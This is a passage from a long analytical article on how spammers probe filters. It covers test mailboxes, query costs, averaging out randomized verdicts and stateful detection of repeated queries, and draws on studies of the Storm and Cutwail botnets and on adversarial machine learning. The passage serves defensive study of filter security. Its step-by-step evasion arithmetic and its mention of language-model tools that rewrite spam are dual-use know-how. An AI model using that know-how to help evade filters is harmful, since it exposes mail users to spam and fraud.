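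When the spammer gains 5 and always pays for his changes, the random choice stops him as completely as the stricter voting rule does and loses half as much legitimate mail. When he gains 8, it does not stop him at all. If he pays only through lost sales, the random choice performs at the average of the two voting rules when he gains 5. When he gains 8, it stops half of his mail, which neither voting rule does. He would rather send a strong pitch that arrives half of the time than a weak one that always arrives.

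Whether choosing at random improves on a fixed vote depends on which changes the spammer has to make to his message. He loses almost nothing by adding good words, so he can keep adding them until his message passes most or all of the filters, and the provider then gains little from choosing at random. If the filters share so few good words that he has to drop "free" or "click" to get past them all, each word he drops loses him sales, and he may prefer to send a message that some of the filters block.

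## What a test mailbox tells a spammer, and what it costs

In most of the game-theory models, the spammer knows the filter, or at least the odds of meeting each of several filters. In practice he has to learn this by testing. Secret and per-user filters protect users only if he can't test much, or if his tests tell him little about how his mailing will be filtered.

### What a sender can observe

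A receiving mail server answers the sending computer at every step of a delivery. The sending computer connects, waits for a greeting, identifies itself, gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, and only then transmits the message. The server can refuse at any step, and returns a code when it does. A refusal before the last step can't be based on the wording, because the server hasn't received the text yet.

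Most refusals come before the mail server has seen the message's text. In *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues studied Storm, one of the dominant spam botnets of 2007 and 2008, by running infected machines under their own control. They analysed 30,186 delivery reports that other infected computers sent back to Storm's operators. Out of every 100 attempts, about 17 succeeded, 79 failed before the server had seen the text, and 4 failed at the stage when the text is sent. The operators could therefore have learned something about their wording from at most 4 of every 83 failures.

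Cutwail's servers sorted delivery results into more categories. Saito and Stringhini (2015), in *Master of Puppets*, examined the source code of its control program and found 17 delivery status codes, including ones for a sent message, an unknown user, a blacklisted sender and a timeout. "Sent" means only that the receiving server accepted the message. The provider can still put it in the spam folder without telling the sender, so the spammer needs a test mailbox to find out.

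In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the difference. They intercepted some of Storm's instructions and added their own test accounts to the delivery lists. Some accounts were at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail, and others were at their university behind a commercial Barracuda filter appliance. The researchers then checked which folder the spam landed in. One campaign advertised a pharmacy, and two tried to get people to install Storm itself. The table shows how many messages reached the inbox per million that Storm tried to send to these accounts.

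| Filter | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 68 | 18 | 23 |
| Yahoo | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Hotmail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barracuda appliance | 1,310 | not tested | 83 |

Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the providers by these figures, which cover a few campaigns over a short period. They also found that Hotmail refused most of the spam at delivery, while Gmail accepted a significant share and then moved it to the spam folder. Storm's delivery reports would have counted all of that mail as successfully delivered.

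A spammer without a mailbox at a provider can put a remote image or a link in each message and watch for image loads or clicks. As Wittel and Wu noted, an image load doesn't show which folder the message was in. Clicks are even less reliable, because many come from crawlers, programs that follow the links in spam to study or block the sites behind them. Kanich and colleagues ran a harmless imitation of the pharmacy site, which was visited from 11,720 internet addresses, and identified about 10% of those addresses as crawlers. The crawlers made 87% of all requests, not counting images, so a spammer who counted every request as a customer's would have overestimated his audience about eightfold.

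Some of these crawlers visit links for honeypots, which are mailboxes that researchers set up to collect spam, so a click may mean that the message reached somebody who is studying it. Almost 30% of the crawlers' visits came within 20 seconds of the spam being sent. Only 10% of the visits by people were immediate, and another 10% came between a week and a month later. Most of the quick responses that would help a spammer adjust his draft come from machines.

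### How spammers have used test accounts

SpamAssassin's developers learned from the documentation for Send-Safe, a spamware program, that the real target of "hash-buster" text was AOL's secret filter. Mason (2004) reported in the blog post *Spam* that Send-Safe's makers recommended an encoding that made every copy of a message look different, and told customers who wanted to get into AOL to use it. The makers explained that it threw off filters that look for many copies of the same message, and they didn't mention open-source systems such as Razor.

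A reader of the news site Slashdot thought that spammers needed a copy of a filter to test against it. Mason replied that they could open an account at AOL, Yahoo, Hotmail or Gmail, or at an internet provider that used the filter they wanted to beat, and send test messages until they found out what worked.

The documentation shows that Send-Safe's makers believed AOL counted copies, but not how they came to believe it. They could have guessed, since a provider as large as AOL receives many copies of the same mailing and has an obvious reason to compare them. Mason presented test accounts as the explanation, but Apache SpamAssassin's wiki later described them only as a possibility. Whether they guessed or tested, the spammers had learned one general fact about the filter, which takes far fewer tests than learning the weights of thousands of words.

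More direct evidence comes from Storm. Kreibich and colleagues found that its operators had set aside one template for a list of four email addresses, all at large providers. A few hours after the first message, the operators sent a modified version of the text to the same four addresses. The researchers suspected that the operators were checking whether a new campaign would get past the providers' filters, but gave few details because law enforcement work was under way at the time.

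For *Spamcraft*, a longer study, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues collected Storm's instructions between November 2007 and November 2008 and identified 188 campaign runs. Nine went to less than a tenth as many addresses as any of the others. With one apparent exception, a German stock scam that looked like a misfire, these runs shared a template number that the operators used for nothing else. Kreibich and colleagues concluded that the runs were brief tests of filters.

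Nine tests in a year is very few. Storm's operators may have run others elsewhere or while the researchers' program was off, but nothing suggests they sent thousands of queries. The longer study found that much of the variety in Storm's templates was trivial, although the earlier one had counted about 22,000 different templates and interpreted them as a sign of constant tuning against filters. In the three most varied kinds of campaign, more than 94% of the different headers differed only in a number inside the message's identification code. The pharmacy campaigns ran for 241 days with almost 70,000 different templates but only ten different message bodies. Storm still varied the text that recipients saw by filling gaps in the templates from word lists, but this required no feedback.

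Little of Storm's pharmacy mail reached inboxes at Gmail, Yahoo or Hotmail either. The providers may have judged the infected computers sending it more than its text, in which case rewording it would not have helped much. Or the operators may never have tested that campaign.

Cutwail's operators seem to have paid more attention to delivering mail than to whether it reached the inbox. In *The Tricks of the Trade*, Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues translated the manual that Cutwail's developers wrote for their customers. The developers advised spammers to make their emails look like friendly personal messages, remove dead addresses from their lists, and finish each mailing quickly so that filters had less time to react. They backed some of this advice with formulas that turned out to be wrong.

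Iedemska and colleagues compared the best and worst tenths of the mailings on Cutwail's servers, which 17 spammers had sent between 2007 and 2010. Most of the successful spammers had adjusted one setting, how often a computer tried again after a network error or a timeout. How long a mailing took made no difference. But this doesn't refute the manual's advice to be quick, because they counted a message as successful if the receiving server accepted it. A filter that has learned to recognise a mailing may still accept it but put it in the spam folder, which Cutwail's records wouldn't show.

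### When a test result doesn't carry over

A spammer with a seed mailbox at the right provider can see which folder his test message lands in, but that result may be out of date by the time he sends the full mailing. In Storm's pharmacy campaign, Kreibich and colleagues counted 557 web domains, each in use for 5.6 days on average. A domain appeared on a public blacklist an average of 18 minutes after they first saw it in use, and half were on the list before that. A draft that reaches the inbox at noon may therefore be blocked by half past twelve because of its link.

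The best evidence of how far one mailbox's results apply to others comes from a study of campaign email, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers opened 34 new accounts at each of Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for the mailing lists of 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections. The 102 accounts received 318,108 messages between July and November 2020. The researchers left 66 accounts untouched and used the other 36 to study how a user's actions change the filter.

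In the untouched accounts, Gmail put 67.6% of Republican mail and 8.2% of Democratic mail in the spam folder. Outlook did so with 75.4% of Republican and 95.8% of Democratic mail, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail. Iqbal and colleagues interpret these gaps as political bias. Each provider treated its 22 untouched accounts much alike, and the names, ages and genders the researchers gave the account holders made no difference. This is more useful to a spammer than the gaps are, because it made one new account a good guide to others at the same provider.

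It was a worse guide to other senders. Iqbal and colleagues matched Republican and Democratic messages that were similar in length, readability, number of links and other features, and separately matched messages with similar vocabulary. At Gmail, the gap between the parties stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison. The filter was using either something in the text that the matching missed or something else, such as the sender's record. They doubted that the providers distrusted the mailing companies that sent most of the messages, because these are among the largest in the world. But their matching didn't cover the reputation of each candidate's own domain or past complaints from recipients. Similarly, if a spammer tests from one address and sends his mailing from thousands of infected computers, the filter may treat the mailing differently from the test.

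The amount of mail may matter too. Gmail put a larger share of each party's mail in the spam folder in weeks when that party sent more (the correlation was about 0.45 for both). A single test message could therefore have a better chance of reaching the inbox than a mass mailing, although the election was also getting closer as the volume grew. Outlook showed no such pattern, and at Yahoo the correlation was positive for Democrats and negative for Republicans.

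The account owner's actions can change the verdict even more. In some accounts, the researchers opened every message daily, which had almost no effect at any provider. In others, they moved all the mail from one folder to the other every five days, and after five rounds the results at Gmail were very different from those in the untouched accounts.

| What the researchers did | Democratic mail in the spam folder | Republican mail in the spam folder |
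|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved all inbox mail to the spam folder | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved all spam-folder mail to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

Outlook and Yahoo hardly responded when the researchers moved mail out of the spam folder. Gmail's filter was clearly personal to some extent in 2020, which supports the case for personal filters, but the experiment can't show what the filter had learned. The mail kept coming from the same candidates, so Gmail may have become more lenient toward those senders without changing the weight it gave any word. In that case, a stranger's spam would get the same treatment in every account. The experiment also used only four accounts for each kind of action at each provider.

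Most of the mail in a spammer's test accounts is his own, which makes their history unusual. If he moves his drafts to the inbox, he may teach the filter to accept them in those accounts but not in other people's. If he never touches them, his account resembles the untouched ones in the experiment, and he learns how the filter treats people who don't sort their mail. Graham thought these might also be the people who buy from spam.

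### The price of a query

A query costs the spammer the price of sending one message plus a share of the price of the account that receives it:

cost of a query = price of sending one message + (price of an account / number of tests it can take)

Sending spam is cheap. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that spammers on a private forum paid about $100 to $500 to have a million messages sent, or 0.01 to 0.05 cents each. A customer could also rent a botnet that sent 100 million messages a day for $10,000 a month, or roughly $3 per million at full capacity. Kanich and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of less than $80 per million.

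The table applies the forum's prices to four of Lowd and Meek's attacks. Its last column assumes the spammer has 34 accounts at a provider and sends each 20 tests a day, about as much mail as the accounts in the political study received.

| Attack | Test messages | Cost of sending them | Time with 34 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of good words, naive Bayes (First-N) | 3,083 | $0.31–$1.54 | 5 days |
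| One low-cost message, in the setting with the fewest queries | 9,000 | $0.90–$4.50 | 13 days |
| List of the best words, maximum entropy (Best-N) | 68,987 | $6.90–$34.49 | 101 days |
| One low-cost message, naive Bayes with a dictionary | 261,000 | $26–$131 | 384 days |

Even the largest attack costs little to send. Time is a bigger obstacle, at least if the spammer tries to make his accounts look ordinary. A provider that retrains its filter every week would interrupt all but the shortest of these slow attacks. A spammer who doesn't mind looking suspicious can go much faster. According to Kreibich and colleagues, an infected computer in the Storm botnet sent 152 messages a minute on average, so one computer could send about 9,000 tests in an hour.

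Providers did not always stop mailboxes from receiving spam on that scale. Kanich and colleagues found that, in one campaign, 0.000542% of the messages for their Yahoo accounts reached the inbox. Even if only one message got through, Storm must have tried to send those accounts more than 184,000 messages.

The price of accounts can matter far more than the price of sending. Suppose, for illustration, that an account costs $1 and can be used for 100 tests before the provider closes it. Each test then costs slightly more than one cent, and the 9,000-query attack costs between $91 and $95. If the provider closes accounts after ten tests, the attack costs over $900. At the forum's prices, sending 10 million messages would cost $1,000 to $5,000, so the attack would add at most a tenth to that cost at 100 tests per account, but could nearly double it at ten.

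A spammer may still find testing worthwhile, because so little of his mail arrives otherwise. If testing raised the share of pharmacy spam that reached Gmail inboxes from 68 per million to 1%, about 150 times as many people would see it. Kanich and colleagues counted only 28 attempts to buy from the pharmacy campaign's 350 million messages. At $80 per million, sending those messages would have cost $28,000, or $1,000 for each attempt.

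Some attacks also take a long time. Lowd and Meek's search for one low-cost message undoes changes one at a time, and each test depends on the result of the one before. If a verdict takes five minutes to appear in the mailbox, 9,000 tests in a row take about a month. The search for good words can be faster because most of its tests are independent, and the spammer can send those all at once. But the provider then receives thousands of nearly identical messages for a few accounts within a short time.

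### How providers can limit or detect testing

A provider can make accounts harder to open, close suspicious ones sooner, or recognise a test and use it against the spammer. Spammers have ways around the first defence. The forum that Stone-Gross and colleagues studied had a vendor section for sending spam through webmail accounts and for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. The defendants in Microsoft's 2010 lawsuit had allegedly opened millions of Hotmail accounts.

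Kreibich and colleagues suggested that a large provider could look for the pattern they saw in Storm, in which a message goes to a few addresses, the filter marks it as spam, and a similar message later goes to many more people. The provider might then notice the start of a campaign and identify the spammer through his use of the test account.

A provider would find it difficult to identify test accounts while the test is going on. If Storm's four addresses were at four different providers, each provider received only two messages a few hours apart, which looks like ordinary mail. Once the mailing has begun, the provider can more easily identify the accounts by searching its records for the earliest similar messages and seeing who received them. By then it is too late to stop that campaign, but the provider knows which accounts to watch when the next one starts. Spammers can avoid this by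 using each account only once, but then the price of accounts matters again.

A provider that finds a spammer's test account can leave it open and let his mail through to it, as Goodman and colleagues suggest, so that every later test misleads him. Saito and Stringhini describe a similar proposal for delivery codes. Spammers remove addresses from their lists when a server reports that the user doesn't exist. A mail server could therefore give this reply to computers it recognises as part of a botnet, and the spammer would delete real addresses. But if it mistook an honest sender for a bot, that sender would delete a real customer's address.

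Delivery reports are also easy to falsify from inside the botnet. Saito and Stringhini set up their own Cutwail server and wrote a program that imitated an infected computer. The server could not check who was reporting, so the program could pose as another machine and send false results. Researchers could do this to mislead a spammer about which of his computers work, but it would not affect a test mailbox, which he reads himself.

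It is hard to tell how much of this any provider does. The three providers in the political study have not disclosed which features their filters use, and they have even less reason to describe how they recognise test accounts. The study shows that new accounts can last. The researchers opened all 102 accounts by hand and collected mail until the end of February 2021, eight months after they began. But these accounts received newsletters from real organizations, which is less suspicious than a series of slightly different advertisements for pills.

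### Automated testing in 2025 and 2026

Storm's operators took a few hours to send a revised message to their four addresses. SpamGPT and TheMailer now automate this procedure, and TheMailer also rewrites the messages that fail. The spammer no longer needs the skill or patience to revise his text, but he still needs accounts and has to wait for each verdict.

A spammer may also need fewer tests than Lowd and Meek's figures suggest. If a language model could usually find a wording that passes within 100 attempts, the limit that Liang and colleagues set for their attack on text classifiers, sending the tests would cost 1 to 5 cents at the forum's 2010 prices. Five accounts receiving 20 messages a day could handle them in one day. Even at $1 per ten tests, the accounts would add only $10. No provider could make testing too expensive at that rate, so its defence would depend on making the test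 results misleading or on detecting the tests.

But Liang and colleagues' attack only had to beat classifiers that judge the text alone. In the political study, Gmail treated messages with similar text very differently depending on which party sent them. If current filters also weigh things other than the text that heavily, a rewritten message can reach the spammer's own mailbox and still fail when he sends it to everyone else from other computers.

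## Whether random decisions hold up against repeated queries

Test messages cost little to send, so a spammer who suspects that a verdict was due to chance can send the same message again. Lowd and Meek expected that he could average the answers if the errors were random and independent. Biggio and colleagues argued that uncertainty about the filter's decision boundary would lead him to make bad choices. Who is right depends on how many repeats he needs and whether the filter makes a new random decision for each one.

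### How averaging removes the noise

Suppose the example filter uses fresh noise of ±0.5. Each text then has a delivery rate, p, which is the share of copies that would arrive if the spammer sent a very large number of them. For a text with a score s between 4.5 and 5.5, p is 5.5 − s. The spammer can't see s, but he can send n copies and count the share that arrives, p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far off this estimate is likely to be:

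P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If he accepts a probability δ of being off by ε or more, the number of copies he needs is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To get within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence, he needs ln 40 / 0.005, or 738 copies.

The noise covers a range one point wide, so a word worth 0.1 points shifts the delivery rate by 10 percentage points. A spammer can tell whether the word helps by sending 738 copies with it and 738 without it. At the prices Stone-Gross and colleagues found on the spammers' forum, the 1,476 messages would cost between 15 and 74 cents. The number of copies needed to test the same word grows with the square of the noise's width.

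| Noise | Shift in delivery rate from a word worth 0.1 | Copies needed to measure a rate to within half that shift |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 10 points | 738 |
| ±1 | 5 points | 2,952 |
| ±2 | 2.5 points | 11,805 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound, and the spammer rarely needs that much precision. To choose between two words, he only has to see which version arrives more often. If his draft is delivered 30% of the time with "invoice" and 70% of the time with "meeting", then with ten copies of each, "meeting" comes out ahead 95% of the time. To tell a 30% rate from a 40% rate with the same confidence, he needs about 130 copies of each.

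A spammer can also test weak words in groups. Ten words that each lower the score by 0.1 lower it by a full point together, which can change a message from always blocked to always delivered. He doesn't learn which words lowered the score most, but he doesn't need to know if he can use all ten. To get a message that nearly always arrives, he can keep adding good words until 59 copies in a row are delivered. A message with a true delivery rate below 95% would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

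By averaging, he can learn more than he could from a fixed filter. No test of the fixed example filter shows that "invoice" has any weight. With fresh noise, adding the word raises the draft's delivery rate from 0% to 30%, and the gap of 40 points between "invoice" and "meeting" shows how far apart their weights are. In effect, the noise gives a patient spammer the scores the provider is trying to withhold, at least for messages near the threshold.

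### What repeatable noise changes

All of this assumes that every copy gets a new random number. With repeatable noise, the spammer has to change something to get one.

| What the number depends on | How he gets a new number | What 738 numbers require |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh noise) | sends another copy | 738 copies to one mailbox |
| Recipient | uses another mailbox | 738 mailboxes |
| Text | changes a neutral word | 738 versions of the text |
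| Time, changing every 15 minutes | waits | 7.7 days |
| Time, changing every four hours | waits | 123 days |

If the random number depends on the recipient, the spammer needs 738 mailboxes to measure a delivery rate. These cost $738 at the illustrative price of $1 each, while sending 738 copies to a single mailbox costs at most 37 cents. But he can evade the filter without measuring the rate. Each mailbox behaves like a fixed filter with its own threshold, and all of them use the same weights. He can therefore learn which words are good from one mailbox, whose answers are always consistent.

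A spammer can't learn from one test mailbox how strict the filter is for other people, but he needs only a few more to get a good estimate. Suppose he opens 19 and lowers his message's score until it reaches all of them. A new recipient's random number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 20, so it is the strictest only one time in 20. On average, the message therefore reaches at least 95% of other recipients, however wide the noise is. With a single test mailbox, the figure is 50%. The calculation fails if the provider recognises his accounts and gives them favourable numbers.

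A provider can block this shortcut by making the number depend on both the recipient and the wording. Every change to the text then produces a new number in every mailbox, so the spammer can no longer compare two texts under the same threshold. He needs about 130 mailboxes to compare two weak words, and 59 to confirm that a text nearly always arrives. He can reuse these mailboxes for later texts, so he pays for them only once unless the provider closes them.

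Noise that depends only on the text is weaker, because a spammer can change the noise by changing a few words. Ten neutral words that he can include or leave out give 1,024 versions with almost the same score, more than the 738 he needs. If the provider calculates the noise from only the message's main features, the spammer has to vary words that affect the score, which makes the average harder to interpret.

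Noise that depends on the time slows the spammer down, and he cannot shorten the periods by spending more money. A provider that changed the number every four hours and retrained its filter weekly would retrain it 17 times before he had collected 738 numbers. But the threshold is fixed within each period, so he can send a message with and without a word at the same moment and compare the verdicts. If the message is near the threshold, a word that changes its score by 0.1 changes the verdict in one period out of ten. He has a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once in 29 periods, which take about seven hours if each lasts 15 minutes and five days if each lasts four hours. He can also test dozens of words in the same periods.

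### Learning a linear filter from unreliable answers

In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues list as an open problem how to evade a filter with a fuzzy boundary, a band of fixed width in which the verdict is uncertain. The example filter with noise of ±0.5 has such a boundary. They point out that even the spammer's goal needs a new definition, because a message can have any chance of arriving. They propose weighing what the spammer loses by changing a message against its chance of success, using a constant λ that sets how much success is worth.

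Suppose the spammer won't drop any words and assigns a penalty of 1 to each word he adds and λ to each blocked message. If λ is 3, adding only "meeting" gives an average penalty of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and adding both good words always gives 2, so he adds only "meeting" and accepts that 30% of his mail will be blocked. If λ is 5, the penalties are 2.5 and 2, so he adds both. Noise therefore makes a spammer who values delivery highly change his message more.

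Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, answered part of the question. They studied companies that charge customers for each query to a machine learning model, and customers who try to copy the model through those queries. Suppose an attack needs q queries when all the answers are true. If the company makes each answer wrong with probability ρ, and ρ is always below one half, the attacker can repeat every query and take the most common answer. He then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

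8q / (1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ)

queries. Applied to the cheapest search by Lowd and Meek, which took about 9,000 tests, and a filter that reverses one verdict in ten, the formula gives about 1.4 million tests with δ at 0.05. This is a generous upper limit. If the spammer sends 19 copies of each test, he has a 96% chance that all 9,000 majority verdicts are right, which makes 171,000 tests in total. At the forum's prices, they would cost $17 to $86 to send.

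Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer queries than plain repetition. It splits the problem into many small ones and allows for the error rate, which the attacker has to know beforehand. On a set of handwritten digits with 64 features, an attacker needed 900 queries to copy a linear classifier almost exactly when every answer was correct, and 36,546 when 40% of the answers were wrong. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, which is also the lowest price per message on the spammers' forum, the cost rose from 9 cents to $3.65. A mail filter that was wrong 40% of the time would be useless, so this kind of noise can't protect a filter at any level its users would accept.

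The proof doesn't cover a fuzzy boundary, where answers become close to a coin toss as a message approaches the threshold. Efficient attacks send most of their queries there, because those queries reveal the most about a fixed filter. In 2014, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defence that exploits this by training a distribution of accurate linear filters and drawing a new one for every query, much as a mail provider might pick one of a hundred sets of weights for each message. Against two common attacks on 15 data sets, the attacker's copy of the filter was typically ten times less accurate than when the filter was fixed.

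Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that their own best attacks failed against this defence too. At the points their method chose to test, the answer was wrong about half the time, so repeating a query and taking the majority answer didn't help. They then beat the defence with a cruder method, which sends inputs in random directions, adds together those that get one verdict and subtracts those that get the other. The chance errors mostly cancel, and the total points in the direction of the average filter's weights. Getting within about 6 degrees of that direction took at most about 10,000 queries, and getting a hundred times closer took about 10 million.

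This second result carries over to mail less well. The attacker could send any combination of numbers, including negative ones, and his random inputs fell on both sides of the boundary. A message can't contain a word a negative number of times, and a filter would pass most random messages. The example filter blocks only two of its 32 possible messages. A spammer who tested random texts would therefore learn very little, so he would have to test texts close to his own draft.

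*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* describes a simulated attacker who dealt with inconsistent answers by submitting each probe several times, keeping only those that consistently passed and treating the rest as blocked. His attacks succeeded 16.7% more often than those of an attacker who trusted each answer. A spammer can do the same without any mathematics by testing each draft several times and discarding any that fails once.

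### Repeating until one copy gets through

An attacker who needs only one mistake may be able to get it by submitting the same input over and over, without averaging the answers. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe this attack in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a randomized classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks with every attempt. A fixed classifier gives the same answer however often the attacker asks. They call the randomized classifier's weakness the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

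A spammer can repeat a query by sending each recipient several copies of the same message. The fixed filter blocks every copy of the draft with "invoice". With fresh noise, each copy has a 30% chance of getting through, so if he sends five to each recipient, 83% of them get at least one. The mailing costs him five times as much, and he has found no good words beyond the first. Noise that depends on the recipient prevents this, because all five copies get the same decision, but noise that depends on the whole text doesn't if he changes a neutral word in each copy.

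Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise pattern every time. On a standard set of small photographs, repeated attempts made the random version less accurate than the fixed one at every setting tested, including the 100 noisy copies per decision that the defence's designers had used.

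Lucas and colleagues also attacked random and fixed versions of three defences with full knowledge of the model. For two of the defences, the fixed version held up about as well as the random one. For the third, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture, the random version kept 88% accuracy under attack and the fixed version 67%. But alternating between two fixed noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns did as well as full randomness. Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness whenever possible, but concede that it hinders attackers who see only the classifier's answers. Spammers facing a secret filter are in this position.

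### Averaging attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have tested randomness far more often on images than on mail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the best-known attack on randomized classifiers. An attacker who has the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change an image to alter the verdict fastest. If the model is partly random, the gradient changes with each calculation. The attack therefore follows the average gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

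The averaging method changed how researchers judge randomized defences. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), anyone proposing one must now check that it doesn't succeed only by hiding the gradient. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes a defence that worked by randomly switching off parts of a neural network, until an attacker averaged over several queries. But *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that averaging did not weaken a defence that randomly altered each incoming image, and notes that no one has shown the method to work against every kind of randomness.

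If SpamAssassin added random noise to its scores, a spammer would be in the same position as these attackers. He could edit his own copy to remove the noise. Randomness can therefore do little for an open-source filter unless each site also keeps something secret.

A provider's secret filter is closer to the case that Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their defence adds a little noise to every incoming image before classifying it. The attacker can't see inside the model, so he makes small changes to an image and watches how the model's scores change. The paper found that the defence's effectiveness depends on the ratio between the size of the noise and the size of the attacker's changes. When both were the same size, one common attack almost never failed. The attacker can make larger changes to overcome the noise, but these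 also make his estimates of the model less accurate. When he made his changes five times as large, the failure rate of two attacks rose from about 5% to more than 22%.

The defence made attacks fail more often, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 96.6% to 93.6% on small photographs and from 74.9% to 73.0% on a more varied collection. Qin and colleagues also tested attackers who repeated each query and averaged the scores. With a limit of 10,000 queries on the small photographs, the strongest attack failed on 30.1% of images without averaging and on only 12.1% when it averaged ten repeats. Averaging helped another attack only a little, reducing its failure rate from 48.4% to 44.3%, and made that attack slightly worse on the more varied collection. Repeating each query ten times used up queries that the attacker could have spent on trying other changes.

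An attacker with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between reliable answers and more answers. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that a small amount of noise neutralised most of eight leading attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues think such work overestimated how well small noise works, because it ignored attackers who respond by making larger changes. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) moved the noise to the network's inner layers, and reports that this helps against both attackers who see scores and those who see only verdicts.

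The study closest to a spammer's situation, *PopSkipJump* (2021), suggests the opposite. Its attackers see only the verdict. It reports that a little noise in the verdicts is usually enough to break the ordinary attacks, so early tests with those attacks gave good reason to think randomized defences worked. The paper's new attack estimates the probability of each verdict near the boundary and repeats a query only as often as the noise there requires, which took far fewer queries than repeating every test and taking the majority. Against this attack, the paper found that randomized defences from major conferences offered "almost no extra robustness" compared with the same models without randomness.

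### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still propose randomized defences and now usually test them against averaging. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all of a model's internal scores by the same random factor before reporting them, which changes how confident the model appears but not its verdict. They compared this with three older defences, using an attack that takes up to 1,000 steps and queries the model one, five or ten times at each step. The table shows how many of the 2,000 small photographs the attacker got the model to misclassify.

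| Where the defence adds randomness | 1 query per step | 5 queries per step | 10 queries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise in the image | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Noise in the scores | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Noise inside the network | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Random factor up to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Averaging ten answers raised the attacker's success by 26 percentage points against small image noise, but by only 6 against the new defence from Dashtbani and colleagues. Their defence is hard to average out because its random factors vary widely. They can use such wide noise because it never affects the verdict, but a mail filter can't apply it to its verdicts. They accept that an attacker who repeats the same query often enough may be able to remove the randomness, and that their defence has limited effect against attackers who see only verdicts.

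Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, also distort a model's scores without changing its verdicts. They first showed that an earlier defence of this type, which uses no randomness, was weaker than it had seemed. An attacker who reversed his search direction whenever he got stuck reduced the model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. They then built a version with jumps in the reported scores to make that tactic unreliable. They say this version makes no difference against attackers who see only verdicts. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) also concerns attackers who see scores.

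A mail provider can withhold its filter's scores, so it doesn't need to add noise to them. A spammer who reads his test mailbox learns only whether each message went to the inbox or the spam folder. Noise can mislead him only if it sometimes changes that result, and such noise also misplaces some real mail. The large gains reported for randomness against attackers who see scores are therefore poor evidence for mail, and the small gains that *PopSkipJump* reports are better evidence.

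### Watching for runs of similar messages

To average out random decisions, an attacker has to send the same or nearly the same input many times. Some defences look for this repetition instead of trying to mislead him. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes the general method, known as stateful detection. The system records past queries, finds the one most similar to each new query, and raises an alarm if the two are too close.

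The first version of stateful detection used account information together with the similarity of queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). Another version, boundary detection, flags accounts that send many queries close to the model's decision boundary, but an attacker who has got that close has probably almost succeeded. A third, Blacklight, reduces each query to a set of short fingerprints and looks for matches. *AdvQDet* describes it as robust against attackers who spread their queries over many accounts.

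Some attacks that use only verdicts can get past Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attackers who adjust the size and direction of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to set off the alarm. It also notes that ordinary queries can be unexpectedly similar, so a system that compares only pairs of queries raises false alarms. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long gaps between queries, which forces the defender to store and search a very long history.

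Large mail providers are better placed to detect repeated queries than many companies that sell access to a model, because they already compare messages to recognise mass mailings. A single mailbox that receives 130 copies of one advertisement in a day is conspicuous. But legitimate mail can also be repetitive. A faulty server may email its owner the same error message every five minutes. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives a similar example of harmless queries that detectors may flag, in which a security camera sends one nearly identical picture after another.

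A spammer can hide his repeats by spreading them over mailboxes and days and by varying the text. Varying the text is harder when he is averaging results to cancel out the filter's randomness, because the copies must all have nearly the same score for the average to be useful. Swapping a few neutral words keeps the score steady but leaves the texts similar, while having a language model rewrite the whole pitch makes them look different but changes the score each time. Dashtbani and colleagues also point out that extra repeats make an attack easier to detect as well as more expensive. A provider that uses noise therefore has more to gain from looking for repeats than one with a fixed filter.

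### Noise, retraining and the speed of testing

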